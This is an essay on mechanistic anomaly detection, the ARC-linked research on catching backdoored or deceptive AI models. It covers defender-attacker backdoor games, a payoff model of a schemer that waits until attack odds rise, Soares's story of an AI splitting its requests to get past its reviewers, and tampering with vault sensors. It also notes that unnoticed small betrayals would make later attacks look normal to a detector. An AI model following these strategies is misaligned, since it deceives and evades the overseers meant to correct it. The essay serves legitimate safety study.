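The defender can win by learning from examples. They label random inputs with the function they received and use these examples to predict its answer on the suspicious input. They repeat this many times with new examples and reject if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. This works because each prediction uses so few examples that they are unlikely to include one where $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the predictions reflect $f$ even if the defender received $f^*$. For instance, with a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, each prediction can use about 200,000 examples, and the proof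 bounds the defender's chance of losing at about 0.15%.

Large neural networks are far more flexible than that. Their VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights, so for a model with a trillion weights, this kind of guarantee would only cover backdoors that affect fewer than roughly one input in a trillion. It would not cover Xu's model that betrays people one time in a billion.

The method also takes exponential time, although a faster version exists for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because the attacker can scramble $f^*$ to hide the backdoor.

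Decision trees permit a defense that doesn't involve learning. A decision tree checks input bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When all input strings are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the checks the tree made on the suspicious input.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker can change the answer on no more than one input in $2^{60}$. A random input has about a one in a billion chance of reaching any particular leaf that is 30 checks deep, so it has less than a one in a million chance of reaching some leaf at least that deep. The functions $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. If both leaves were less than 30 checks deep, more than one input in $2^{60}$ would reach both, so at least one of them must be 30 or more checks deep. It is almost never the leaf in $f$,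 because the attacker chose $f$ before knowing the trigger. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches a leaf 30 or more checks deep, and will be wrong less than once in a million games.

Christiano and his coauthors call this a mechanistic defense because it uses the way the function computed its answer. That is closer to what ARC wants for real models, but they wrote that they lacked examples of such defenses.

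The paper also acknowledges a flaw in the comparison with deceptive models. In the game, the attacker's method has to work for a random trigger, whereas the situations in which a deceptive policy misbehaves depend on its architecture and training. A defense that learns from examples may therefore win only by exploiting the trigger's randomness. Such a defense is also unsatisfying because a similar learning process is supposed to have produced the deception. The paper suggests giving the defender more information about how the attacker built the function. The awestover notes include that idea among others, such as letting the attacker choose a trigger as long as it meets some condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

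In all these versions, a bad output is one where $f^*$ differs from $f$, which in the analogy is a fully cooperative model. But developers worried about a real AI don't have a cooperative version of it, so they can't define bad outputs this way.

### A slow model as the standard

Safe distillation fills that gap by assuming a trustworthy model exists. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC, describes the setting in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). A trusted model $T$ is safe but slow, because it uses long chains of reasoning. Developers train a second model, $U$, to do the same tasks much faster, but they worry that $U$ might give good answers only in training. An anomaly is a case where $U$ acts differently than $T$ would.

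Running $T$ every time would reveal these cases but would defeat the purpose of having $U$. The task is to detect them in about the time that $U$ takes to run. For simplicity, Matolcsi assumes that both models answer yes-or-no questions, so that $U$ can learn to agree with $T$ almost always. The detector can make some mistakes, but it should rarely raise false alarms and should be very likely to detect when $U$ turns against its developers.

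This version is strictly easier than the original problem because nobody has to decide what counts as a normal reason. According to Matolcsi, ARC thinks it definitely has to be able to solve this version before it can solve the general one. There is some reason to think a solution exists. Since $U$ can solve the same problems as $T$, the right parts of $U$ should contain enough information to predict $T$'s answers.

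It is much less clear how a detector would use $T$ to find those parts. Matolcsi had the impression that ARC hoped to match circuits in $U$ with circuits that play an equivalent role in $T$. He thinks chess shows how hard that would be. Let $U$ be a very good chess AI and $T$ the minimax algorithm, which searches every possible continuation to the end of the game and would take exponential time. The two will often choose the same move, but $U$ does so through a pattern of neural activations rather than a search like $T$'s. Matolcsi can't imagine finding parts of the search that correspond to parts of the network. Without such correspondences, the proposed method can't explain why $U$ and $T$ usually agree, or detect when $U$ makes a bad move on purpose.

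He expects similar trouble in realistic cases, where $U$ answers in a single forward pass and $T$ reasons at length. If the models can also search the web or consult people, an explanation of why they agree has to include facts about those sources, which nobody can derive from either model's weights.

The chess example is a strong objection to matching circuits, but it doesn't show that the problem is badly defined or that every other method would fail. In the online discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano described a different way to catch a chess AI that has stopped trying. An explanation of how the AI works should let people estimate its chance of winning from a given position, using the rules of chess and the workings of both players, with less computation than playing out many games. If trying to win makes the AI more likely to win, the explanation has to capture that, so the estimate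 will be lower in games where the AI isn't trying, even though the explanation will never include a statement that it isn't.

This approach requires an explanation of the chess AI, which Christiano expects to be as hard to find as one for a language model. It also requires a precise definition of winning, and most of what people want from an AI has no precise definition. It does not require a minimax algorithm or any matching of circuits.

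The safe distillation definition does not distinguish honest mistakes from lies, because $U$ departs from $T$ whether it misjudges a difficult position or lies about it. It also does not capture outputs that look good for the wrong reason, because it accepts any answer that matches $T$'s, however $U$ arrived at it. This is a problem when $T$ is wrong. For example, if $T$ used camera footage to judge whether the diamond was safe, rigged footage could fool it, and if $U$ gave the same answer, nothing would count as an anomaly.

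### ARC's verdict in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has stated some related ideas much more precisely. The mathematician Timothy Gowers's "no-coincidence principle" holds, roughly, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) proposes a formal version for a restricted setting. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduces the matching sampling principle, which ARC calls a semi-formalization of the belief behind its research. Under this principle, for any network architecture and any degree of precision, some method that works from a network's weights can estimate its behavior at least as well as sampling does, on average over random networks of that type. ARC's two principles concern whether explanations exist and how well they predict behavior. Neither defines what it would mean for a new output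 to have a different reason from earlier ones.

Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned the hope for anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He was speaking for himself and not for the whole organization. He wrote that he "can't even begin to articulate" how the method would work, and he didn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC could. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic that it was possible. Anomaly detection is the only ingredient he marked as optional in his list of what ARC needs to align a powerful AI.

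His post is still the newest entry on the Alignment Research Center (ARC) blog, but Christiano has since returned to lead ARC and has written and spoken about its plans. A 2026 comment under Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, evidently by Christiano, describes much clearer answers than ARC had in 2025 about how to explain a model, including a family of estimators with different computing budgets. In *Explaining computational phenomena*, a talk on August 31, Christiano (2026) presented a formal version of the conjecture that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The conjecture is one of the premises of anomaly detection, but it doesn't imply that the explanation of a model's good behavior would fail to cover a betrayal.

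*Returning to ARC* reports that Christiano still believes explanations will help people define what they want from an AI in terms of the causes of what they observe. ARC hasn't spent much time on the idea recently because he thinks the main obstacle will probably be finding explanations at all.

In the discussion, Christiano described asking an estimator how likely it was that something would look "horribly wrong" if people investigated an incident. He expected this probability to jump when a model started trying to take over, unless an investigation wouldn't notice the takeover. To deal with that case, people would have to define the diamond as whatever normally causes the patterns on their cameras and other instruments. He had some thoughts about why that should work but called them "far from a complete story".

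## The case that a betrayal would count as the normal reason

Christiano and Xu's argument depends on something in the model changing when it betrays people. Critics doubt that such a change is necessary. A deceptive policy could follow one rule from the start of training through the attack, in which case the explanation of its good behavior might also apply to the attack.

### One rule for every day

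Suppose a model wants power in the long run and compares two options each day. Honest work is worth 10 points to it. An attack is worth 1,000 points if it succeeds and costs 100 if it fails, because developers would then retrain the model. If $p$ is the chance of success, attacking pays when

$$1000p - 100(1-p) > 10,$$

which is whenever $p$ is above 0.1. During training, developers watch closely and $p$ is about 0.01, so an attack is worth −89 points and the model works honestly. A year into deployment $p$ has risen to 0.5, an attack is worth 450 points, and the model attacks. On both days it picked the option that was worth more.

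This rule correctly explains the training record, and it explains the attack equally well. A detector that checks whether the attack happened for the same reason as the honest work would therefore probably find that it did.

Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, thinks a schemer (a deceptive policy) always does whatever is useful at the moment for gaining power later. In his view, it behaves well in training and betrays people afterwards for the same "usual reason".

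Filan raised a similar objection using the example of ordinary learning. Someone who takes up chess has to think about tempo and position for the first time, but at a very high level their reasoning has the same structure as before. If "the same" is that loose, Filan argued, it also describes the reasoning of an AI that is always just waiting until it can take over. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

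The rule doesn't have to involve a long-term plan. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano also worries about models that simply seek reward. Such a model behaves well while good behavior scores best and cheats once it can do so without a penalty. He sees no conceptual gap between a model that hacks into the AI model host Hugging Face for reward and a smarter one that tries to seize control of the US government. He is comparing weaker models with stronger ones, not one model before and after deployment. Still, if one drive can produce such different acts, it's fair to ask why a detector would find only some of them abnormal.

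### An alarm or an early warning

People hope for two different things from an explanation of good behavior. One hope is that the explanation will fail to cover an attack when it comes, which would alert developers. The other is that the explanation already contains the deception, so developers could learn of the danger before any attack.

The one-rule argument is an objection to the alarm but not to the early warning, and accepting it means accepting much of what the early warning needs. In the example, an explanation covers both the honest work and the attack only if it includes the payoffs and the role of $p$. Anyone who understood that explanation on the first day of training could set $p$ to 0.5 and see that the model would attack.

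ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read its explanations, so a program would have to read them. *Returning to ARC* describes the idea that if you know mechanistically why a model's predictions are good on the training set, you can predict when they will get worse under new conditions, for instance because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

The plan Winer outlined for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also relies on early warning. Researchers would monitor training for structure as it appears in the model and use that structure to improve an estimator of the model's behavior. They would then estimate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and train it until the estimate is small enough. They could do this before the model ever misbehaves. But the estimator needs a description of the inputs the model will receive in use, and ARC has spent little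 time on that part.

The early warning works only if the explanation contains the rule itself, and people disagree about whether it would. The alarm can work with a less detailed explanation, but if it is the only safeguard, people will be using a hostile model all along and relying on the detector to catch its first attack.

### Too narrow or too broad

Matolcsi argues that a narrow definition of "the normal reason" may make the detector raise false alarms whenever deployment brings something unfamiliar, while a broad one includes the attack. He allows that there may be a good definition between the two, but he never understood why ARC believed that one had to exist. He also finds the details hard to argue about while nobody knows what the algorithm would look like.

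Xu gave Filan an example of how similar the two kinds of case can be. A meteor is heading for Earth, and people want their AI to do something drastic to deflect it. A deceptive AI sees the same meteor and concludes that people will be too distracted to stop a robot rebellion. Filan wasn't sure what notion of a reasoning mechanism would distinguish the two cases.

In the example with the payoffs, Christiano's minimum test does flag the attack, because one sub-explanation holds the value of attacking fixed at −89, its level in training. Under that sub-explanation, honest work always has the higher value, which accounts for all of the training behavior but not the attack. The model has only one rule, but the rule depends on $p$, which never got high enough during training to affect the choice.

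The same method also flags harmless changes. Suppose the model has a third option, shutting off the water, which is worth 2 points on every training day and 50 on the day a pipe bursts. A sub-explanation that holds this value at 2 explains the whole training record but not the model's sensible reaction to the burst pipe. So here the test matches the narrow meaning of "normal reason" and raises the same false alarms.

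The broad meaning applies again if the network never computes a separate value for attacking. A planner might score thousands of plans with a single general-purpose routine. That routine may then be the only thing to hold fixed, and every explanation of the honest work has to include it.

For deceptive models in particular, Christiano was willing to consider the narrow meaning. In a 2022 note for the Alignment Research Center, he suggested that it may be acceptable just to flag unfamiliar situations and have people oversee the model in them. This would take more work the more often such situations come up, and Matolcsi expects them to be common.

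### Deception made of ordinary parts

The one-rule model has had a hostile aim from the start. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, considers how a model could become deceptive without such an aim. *Deep Deceptiveness* argues that deceiving people often helps to reach a goal, and that a system good at exploiting useful facts about the world in general will tend to exploit this one. Soares therefore argues that deception is not a simple property of thoughts that training could remove.

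He illustrates this with a story he calls fanciful. An AI sends instructions for experiments to a biology lab, and its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that resembles deception. The AI notices that long, unfamiliar instructions lead to long delays. The delays happen because people review the instructions, but the AI can't think about that directly.

When the AI's reasoning stalls, it translates the problem into an abstract graph, a method that has helped it with other hard problems and that it also uses for strategy games and network routing. It searches the graph and finds that it can get around its reviewers by waiting for a particular weekday and sending a dozen or so much smaller requests first. Every method it used is also useful for innocent problems.

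Soares was criticizing proposals to train AI systems not to deceive, and said he wasn't responding to work like ARC's. A mechanistic anomaly detector doesn't look for deceptive thoughts, so their absence wouldn't mislead it. The detector might raise an alarm here, because the AI had never before used this search on its own reviewers. But a capable system constantly combines old methods in new ways, and Soares thinks that training it not to would cripple it. A detector that flagged every new combination would flag much of the system's useful work, which is the narrow side of Matolcsi's dilemma.

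An early warning is harder to get in his story, because during training the AI has no plan to deceive anyone. Even a complete explanation of its good behavior would contain only ordinary problem-solving habits. To foresee the deception, an estimator would have to work out what those habits lead to in a situation that never came up in training.

The safeguard Soares sketches resembles anomaly detection. Developers could whitelist the domains in which the AI thinks. The AI would alert people whenever a new combination of methods sharply raised its expected chance of success, and many competent reviewers would examine each case. He thinks this would require a much deeper understanding of the AI than people seem to expect to need.

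In his post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer wants to divide a model into simple, independent pieces that can't combine to produce a bad outcome. Many of ARC's estimation methods already add up terms that are uncorrelated as far as anyone can tell. That is still well short of dividing a system that plans into independent pieces, and Winer concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find learned structure and use it.

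### Small betrayals in the training data

The model in the payoff example never acted against people during training. Matolcsi points out that a real deceptive model might have done so in small ways that nobody could see, so a later attack might not be completely unprecedented. He thinks it is probably impossible to build a training set that is both diverse enough and free of misbehavior.

Christiano's test can handle contamination only if the fraction of contaminated examples in the clean set is at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the clean set has a million examples. If the model quietly worked against its users in 2,000 of them, a sub-explanation without the mechanism responsible would account for only 99.8% of the set, below the 99.9% the test requires. Every sub-explanation that met this threshold would have to include the mechanism, so an attack that used it would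 count as normal. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.003 would solve this but cause more false alarms.

The calculation assumes that the small betrayals and the attack share a mechanism, which is far from certain. A model that hides a flaw in some code and later seizes a company's servers may rely both times on the same judgment that nobody will stop it, but little else would be the same. A detector that treats the seizure as a separate mechanism would still flag it.

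Training might remove some of the deception on its own. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* considers what happens to a deceptive model under reinforcement learning, which rewards and penalizes what a model does. If the model sometimes attacks by mistake, training corrects it. If it never does, its reasoning about whether it is in training always gives the same answer and may degrade. In both cases, Redwood Research argues, there are more ways for the model to end up too cautious than to eventually attack. But a capable model that examines its own beliefs might keep its reasoning accurate.

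Reinforcement learning can't correct an act that nobody notices, though, and unnoticed acts are the ones that contaminate a clean set. A model that had read about anomaly detection would have a motive to commit them, since each one makes the next look more normal.

Contamination weakens the early warning less. If the small betrayals are too common for a sub-explanation to leave out, the explanation has to account for them and so contains more evidence of the deception.

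### A goal is not yet an explanation

Xu's demand that an explanation name particular steps, not just a goal, is also his reply to the one-rule view. Filan argued that if an AI is capable enough, knowing what it wants is enough to predict what will happen. Xu agreed that there is a "compelling sense" in which this is valid, but he still required explanations to name the steps.

The payoff example gives some support to Xu. "The model does whatever serves its aim" predicts honest work on the training days only when combined with the fact that $p$ was below 0.1 on those days, and $p$ is not below 0.1 on the day of the attack. The check for day 50 plays the same role in Filan's earlier example. Once the explanation is detailed enough to account for the good record, it contains a premise that the attack violates.

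In the online discussion of the Alignment Research Center note, Christiano made a similar point about lying. Suppose we want to explain why a model's answers are coherent. In training, they are coherent because they describe a coherent world, but when the model lies, they are coherent because it doesn't want to look incoherent. The model may have had the same aim all along, but the coherence now has a different cause.

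This reply works only if the model's computation reflects the difference, as it must in a deceptive policy that waits for an opportunity. In the vault problem, the reporter that predicts what a person would believe doesn't meet this condition. When rigged footage shows a diamond, this reporter goes through the same steps as it does with genuine footage and gives the wrong answer. Even a very detailed explanation of its answers would cover the false one too. ARC's proposal avoids this problem by explaining the predictor instead of the reporter.

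Xu also considered leaving the policy out of the explanation. A separate predictor would work out the consequences of a proposed action, and the detector would check whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. It would then not matter why the policy chose the action. Filan objected that developers would need either to find the predicting part inside a network or to build the network with separate parts. Xu had in mind a third option, an external predictor that could predict as much as the policy. But he didn't know how to ensure this, and he didn't find this version particularly plausible.

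### A policy too weak to deceive

The clean set may be contaminated because it comes from the model under suspicion. Xu suggested to Filan comparing the trained policy with a network whose weights are still random, which would provide a reference that can't have hacked the sensors.

This could expose a policy that has tampered with the cameras in every training example, which an ordinary clean set would never reveal. But a random policy can't stop a thief, so the diamond stays in the vault only if nobody manages to take it. A skilled defense would therefore look just as new as tampering. To avoid confusing the two, the comparison would have to cover only how the diamond comes to appear on camera, not how it stayed in the vault.

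Comparison with a random network is less useful for detecting a model that is waiting to attack. A random network harms nobody because it can't carry out a plan. The deceptive model harms nobody because an attack wouldn't yet serve its goals, and an honest model harms nobody because it is doing what people asked. Both trained models differ from the random one, so that difference alone wouldn't show which one is deceptive.

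Comparing each stage of training with the previous one might help, since each change would be smaller and people could examine it. But they would still have to recognize the change that made the model deceptive, which might look like an ordinary gain in planning ability.

Xu found all of this complicated and thought it would be simpler to consider a system that only predicts. The simplest version of that case assumes that the predictor is honest. Filan pointed out that this might be false, and Xu agreed that the assumption is unrealistic in many cases.

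## The case that harmless novelty would look just as suspicious

Suppose the predictor is honest and the detector catches every case of sensor tampering. The vault's owner still has a problem if the detector also raises an alarm whenever something harmless happens for the first time. Christiano himself warned of this in his 2022 note for the Alignment Research Center, writing that anomaly detection might "work too well".

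### Three ways to keep a diamond on camera

His example is a small causal graph of a vault with two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both sensors look right if nobody tries to steal the diamond, if somebody tries and a clever defense stops them, or if a thief takes it and tampers with both sensors. The diamond is safe only in the first two cases.

Christiano believed that his minimum test could probably distinguish tampering from a defense, but it may also distinguish a defense from cases where nobody attempted a theft. Suppose the clean set contains no robberies. "Nobody tried to steal it" then accounts for every example, so a sub-explanation can omit the other two paths and still explain training well enough. When the first thief arrives, the AI can stop the thief or fake both readings. A sub-explanation containing only "nobody tried" covers neither plan, so both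 score 0 and the detector flags both, even if the model fully understands how to stop a thief.

Changing the tolerance $\varepsilon$ doesn't help, because defenses and tampering both have probability 0 in this clean set. Better screening could fix the false alarm about the thief in the air duct by removing bad examples, but it doesn't help here because this clean set has no examples of successful defenses. Developers could add some robberies, and the detector would accept successful defenses if they were common enough. It might still flag a defense that none of the examples contained.

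Christiano traces the difficulty to defining "the diamond is safe" as the normal reason for a sensor to look right. With a single sensor, that reason could be that light from the diamond reaches the lens, that the diamond is in the room, or that nobody came to take it. The owner cares about the second, but a single sensor gives no way to distinguish it from the others, and Christiano concluded that the problem didn't seem fixable in that case. The remedies he proposed compare several sensors.

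Xu explained to Filan that the diamond in this analogy stands for a person who is happy, healthy and alive. Xu wants an AI to be able to protect people by building a new kind of shield against meteors, or by defending them against other AIs. A detector that accepted only familiar kinds of protection would fail in the situations where people most needed help.

### What changes inside the model

Suppose the year was 2023 in every training example and is now 2024. The model's internal representation of the year takes a value it has never had before, so Xu's rule for catching the attack on day 50 would flag this harmless change too. In both cases a quantity that never varied in training has a new value, and the rule doesn't consider what the model does next, which is where the cases differ.

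Even so, a new year can matter. Filan mentioned Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which argued with users who insisted that it was 2023. No user had told it in training that the year was 2023. An alarm about the date would have been useful in that case.

When an AI journalist encounters its first coup, its belief about what is happening in Russia is new, but the steps from camera footage to article stay the same. Xu therefore hoped the coup would raise no alarm. Filan responded with a harder version, in which the AI is a robot running the Russian military command. Its own units followed orders in every training example, and now some of them don't. The robot may be applying the same general principles as before, but it has to solve a problem it has never had to think about, and its plans depend on the answer.

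In the meteor example, the new quantity is the model's belief that a meteor is about to hit Earth. This belief changes in the same way whether the AI wants to deflect the meteor or exploit it. The two cases differ later, in what the plan is meant to achieve. A detector that reacts to the belief, or to the sudden rise in the value of drastic action, flags both cases alike.

Filan also imagined the devil demanding a game of chess that the AI must win to keep the diamond. Until now the AI has protected the diamond by building walls. Its actions now keep the diamond safe by way of an entire chess game, but the diamond still causes the camera image in the same way as before. Xu first hoped that the planning would not count as anomalous, but he found this "kind of iffy" because he didn't really know what he meant by a mechanism. He then conceded that the chess game was probably a different mechanism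 from the walls, and called this the heart of the problem outside the training distribution.

In Matolcsi's example, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the diamond also moves. A thief sends in a swarm of nanobots, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The thief's nanobots have already grabbed the diamond, but it falls back into place before it can leave the vault. The usual explanation of steady footage, that the diamond hardly moves, is briefly false. The diamond keeps its shape for the usual reason, but it is back on its pedestal because of a battle that relied on new physics. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could draw a boundary that counts this battle as normal and sensor tampering as anomalous.

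### The same algorithm with bigger numbers

Xu replies that nearly every input is new in some way, yet models don't usually behave erratically, because they reuse general methods. He hopes "mechanism" will turn out to refer to these methods, so that a model adding unusually large numbers would raise no alarm.

Specifying what makes adding large numbers the same as adding small ones takes some work. Suppose a model trained on four-digit numbers adds column by column, with a separate internal unit for each digit of the answer. Two four-digit numbers never add up to more than 19,998, so the unit for the hundred-thousands digit was always 0 in training. If a user asks for 412,000 plus 305,000, that unit becomes 7. The rule that flags any quantity that was constant in training and then changes would flag this unit, but Xu's remark about addition implies that it shouldn't.

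One could try to reconcile the two cases by asking which facts the explanation of the training record depends on. To explain why the model's sums were correct, it is enough to show that it handles each column correctly. The hundred-thousands don't have to be 0, because the model would get that column right anyway. But the explanation of the day-50 model's record depends on the date check coming out true, because otherwise the model attacks. By this standard the bigger numbers are harmless and the attack is not. A new year is also harmless if the model only uses it to date letters.

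But the minimum test is stricter, because it flags an input if even one adequate sub-explanation fails on it. A sub-explanation that keeps the first five columns and drops the sixth gets every training sum right but gives 17,000 for the new one, so the detector flags the new sum. If the network instead used the same weights for every column, there might be no separate sixth-column mechanism to drop, and the detector would not flag the sum, even though most people would say that both networks add in the same way.

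If we relaxed the test to pass any output covered by at least one adequate explanation, the addition and the new year would pass. So would the attack by the model that always picks the option worth the most to it. This is Matolcsi's choice between a narrow and a broad definition again, and Xu's addition example doesn't avoid that choice. The example works because everyone already agrees about what addition is.

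### How different a drill has to be

In Matolcsi's other example, which is much more ordinary than a nanobot battle, a thief attacks the vault with a somewhat different type of drilling machine than usual, and the AI stops the thief. The new quantity might be the predicted time to get through the door, say 40 minutes when it had always been at least 50. Matolcsi expects constant false alarms in cases like this.

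By Matolcsi's account, the rest of ARC agreed that a detector based only on a set of examples would probably raise false alarms about things like the nanobots. But they thought that if the AI wasn't tampering with anything, a situation would have to be more outlandish than a new drill to raise one. Matolcsi isn't sure the disagreement is meaningful, because no algorithm exists that could settle it.

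Matolcsi and his colleagues may disagree partly because they have different views of what models are like inside. In his note for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano allows that a messy model may be full of heuristics, perhaps a thousand for why an image stays the same over time. Suppose thieves use drills in 1% of the clean examples and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%. If the model estimates drilling times with one general method, every plausibly good sub-explanation has to include that method, and a new drill only changes the method's input. But if the model has learned a separate rule of thumb for each of 20 equally common drills, each rule accounts for only 0.05% of the examples, which is less than $\varepsilon$. A sub-explanation can then leave out any one rule, so the detector raises an alarm even for drills it has seen before. Matolcsi would be right about this second model, and his colleagues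 about the first.

ARC can't rely on the more favorable answer, because it is looking for methods that work in the worst case. Matolcsi reports that the team therefore agreed it needed a way to distinguish harmless novelty from tampering, however common false alarms turned out to be. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand objections to its plans. In an online reply, one of its researchers named false alarms as one of the three most serious objections, along with the difficulty of estimating very small probabilities and regularities in the data that a model's weights can't explain. The researcher said Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve all three.

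### Why more clean examples don't help

Xu's $1/N$ estimate of the false alarm rate holds only if the new input comes from the same distribution as the $N$ clean examples. Suppose a developer collects a million clean examples during 2023. On the first day of 2024, every input contains a year that the clean set doesn't, and this would be true even if the developer had collected a billion examples in 2023.

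Filan pointed out that unfamiliar things happen even in a distribution that never changes, so he wasn't sure what distinguished the easy half of the problem from the hard half. Xu answered that the main question is whether it is acceptable to flag everything rare and new. If it is, the whitelist is enough, and he would call that the in-distribution case even if the label isn't quite accurate.

The number of alarms people have to review also depends on this. If the world doesn't change, new mechanisms eventually stop appearing, so about seven reviews in a billion uses might be enough. If the world instead produces one new mechanism for every 20,000 uses, the same billion uses will set off 50,000 alarms, and the rate won't fall as the whitelist grows. Thieves may even raise the rate, since they have a reason to pick tools the vault's defenders haven't seen.

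### When people review the alarms

Fifty thousand reviews may be feasible. At an hour each, they would take one person about 25 years of full-time work, which is not much for a system that people have used a billion times. It is less clear whether the reviewers can judge what they are looking at.

Xu's conditions for the whitelist are that the world doesn't change too fast, the AI doesn't have to take new actions that people don't really understand, and people can take their time to decide. Some of the cases above meet them. Anyone can confirm that it is now 2024. An editor can check reports of a coup against other sources before publishing. People could even review the game against the devil if there is time between moves, because they can verify that each move is legal and see who won.

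The nanobot battle fails all three conditions. It might be over in seconds, nobody understands the physics, and reviewers can't settle the question from the footage, because an alarm means the footage may be unreliable. Whether the meteor case meets the conditions depends on the warning time. Engineers with ten years could study the AI's plan and test parts of it, but with ten days they would have to approve a plan they couldn't follow or let the meteor hit, and blocking the AI would be no safer than trusting it.

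An alarm also gives reviewers no information if it would have gone off either way. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI would use a meteor as cover for an attack. If the detector is certain to flag both an attack and an honest attempt to deflect the meteor, the chance is still 1% after the alarm. A deceptive policy could exploit this by waiting for an emergency. If reviewers then approved its act by mistake, the mechanism would go on the whitelist and the next attack of the same kind wouldn't raise an alarm.

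Christiano thought that a detector with this flaw would still be worth having. An AI barred from some new mechanisms can still outperform any person. It might coordinate locks and patrols in a way no human could understand, as long as the diamond still appeared on camera for the usual reason. How much an AI could do within this limit depends on how its reasoning is organized. Christiano also thought that flagging unfamiliar situations for people to oversee may be enough with deceptive models, but not for eliciting latent knowledge. There, the owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there under an unfamiliar plan, and knowing that the plan is unfamiliar doesn't tell them.

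Similarly, Xu told Filan that if researchers solved only the version with an unchanging distribution, they would get a defense against deceptive models, though possibly not all of them. They would also get a form of eliciting latent knowledge, but he didn't expect it to be very useful.

Review gets even more complicated when the AI's good work changes the reviewers. Filan described two people who watch camera feeds to check that humanity is doing well, and an AI that keeps them from getting sick or helps them concentrate. Suppose each of them used to misjudge one case in 100, independently, so that they disagreed about twice in 100 cases. If the AI's help cuts their errors to one in 1,000, they disagree only about twice in 1,000. The AI has changed the correlation between the two people, who act as sensors, and tampering with both would also change that correlation. Almost anything an AI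 did to improve people's lives might have a similar effect.

Xu wasn't sure what a detector would do here. His baseline was that people would design all improvements to the sensors, while the AI only protected them from harm. If they added a sixth camera to a vault with five, the AI would ignore it until they supplied a new clean set in which the diamond looked safe on all six. They could use the first five cameras to check that set. He thought this should work if changes were slow enough for people to verify after each one that everybody was still alive. It would fail if someone upgraded all the cameras at once and people no longer knew how any of them worked.

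## Attempts to separate tampering from harmless novelty

If a detector raises an alarm at every new kind of defense, the vault's owner can't use it to choose a defense against a new kind of thief. In his interview with Filan, Xu proposed splitting the explanation of why the camera shows a diamond into two parts. The first part covers how the diamond came to be safe, and here the owner accepts any cause, such as the AI locking a door or building a wall. The second covers how a safe diamond leads to a picture of a diamond, and here the owner wants the usual process, in which light from a real diamond reaches a working lens. In Xu's terms, the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but be there "for any reason".

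In the online discussion of the Alignment Research Center note, a commenter called Vaniver argued that people will typically want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. For example, nobody can require a new drug to cure a cancer for the normal reason if no drug has ever cured it. But there is a normal reason why healthy patients look healthy, and Christiano agreed that this is the part to check. The patient should look healthy on camera for the normal reason but doesn't have to stay healthy for the normal reason. Vaniver doubted that this would extend to designs for a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure built around a star to collect its energy, because nobody has ever seen one and so there is no normal way for a working one to look.

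A detector can't split the explanation by looking for a step labeled "the diamond is safe", because a model's internal steps aren't labeled and may not match human concepts. ARC has considered finding the step by comparing sensors, or instead looking for a weakness that tampering has and actually protecting the diamond lacks.

### Two sensors and a common cause

For the vault with a camera and a pressure plate, Christiano proposed tracing the causes of each sensor's reading back to where they meet. They meet at "the diamond is safe" if nobody tried to steal it or if a clever defense stopped a thief, but not if a thief took the diamond and tampered with both sensors.

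Xu illustrated the idea with a case where the diamond is in the vault in half of the clean examples, and both sensors then register it. When the diamond is absent, each sensor still comes on with probability 0.001, independently of the other. Each sensor is therefore on in about 50% of the examples. If the sensors were unrelated, both would be on in about 25% of the examples. Both are actually on in about 50%, and an explanation has to account for the difference.

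Let $D$ be 1 when the diamond is there and 0 when it isn't, and let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be 1 when the camera or the plate comes on falsely. The readings are $C = D + N_1$ and $P = D + N_2$. Both sensors are on when the product of the readings is 1:

$$CP = D^2 + D N_1 + D N_2 + N_1 N_2 = D + N_1 N_2.$$

The middle terms vanish because a sensor can't come on falsely while the diamond is there. On the clean set, $D$ averages 0.5 and $N_1 N_2$ averages $0.5 \times 0.001 \times 0.001$, or one in two million, so the second term accounts for only about one in a million of the joint readings. Xu supposed that an explanation has to cover 99.9% of what happens in training, and an explanation can easily do that without including this term.

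If an AI now lets the thief take the diamond and turns on both sensors itself, then $D = 0$ and $N_1 = N_2 = 1$. The joint reading is 1, and all of it comes from the term that the explanation left out. The reading now depends entirely on a step that training hardly needed, which Xu treats as a sign that something has changed.

The minimum test alone also flags new defenses, so Christiano adds a rule. The sub-explanation must also account for the camera's reading on the new input and, separately, for the plate's reading. Among the sub-explanations that meet these requirements, the test looks for the one that explains as little as possible of why the two readings occur together.

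Suppose the AI builds a wall, which it never did in training, and the wall stops the thief. Neither sensor has misfired, so the only way to account for the camera's reading is that the wall kept the diamond safe and the camera registered it. The sub-explanation has to include the wall and the link from a safe diamond to both sensors being on together, because that link accounts for nearly every joint reading in training. These two pieces explain the joint reading, so the detector raises no alarm.

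Under tampering, the sub-explanation has to include "tampering turned on the camera" and "tampering turned on the plate", but it can omit the link from tampering to both being on together, which was almost never needed in training. The joint reading can then go unexplained, in which case the detector raises an alarm.

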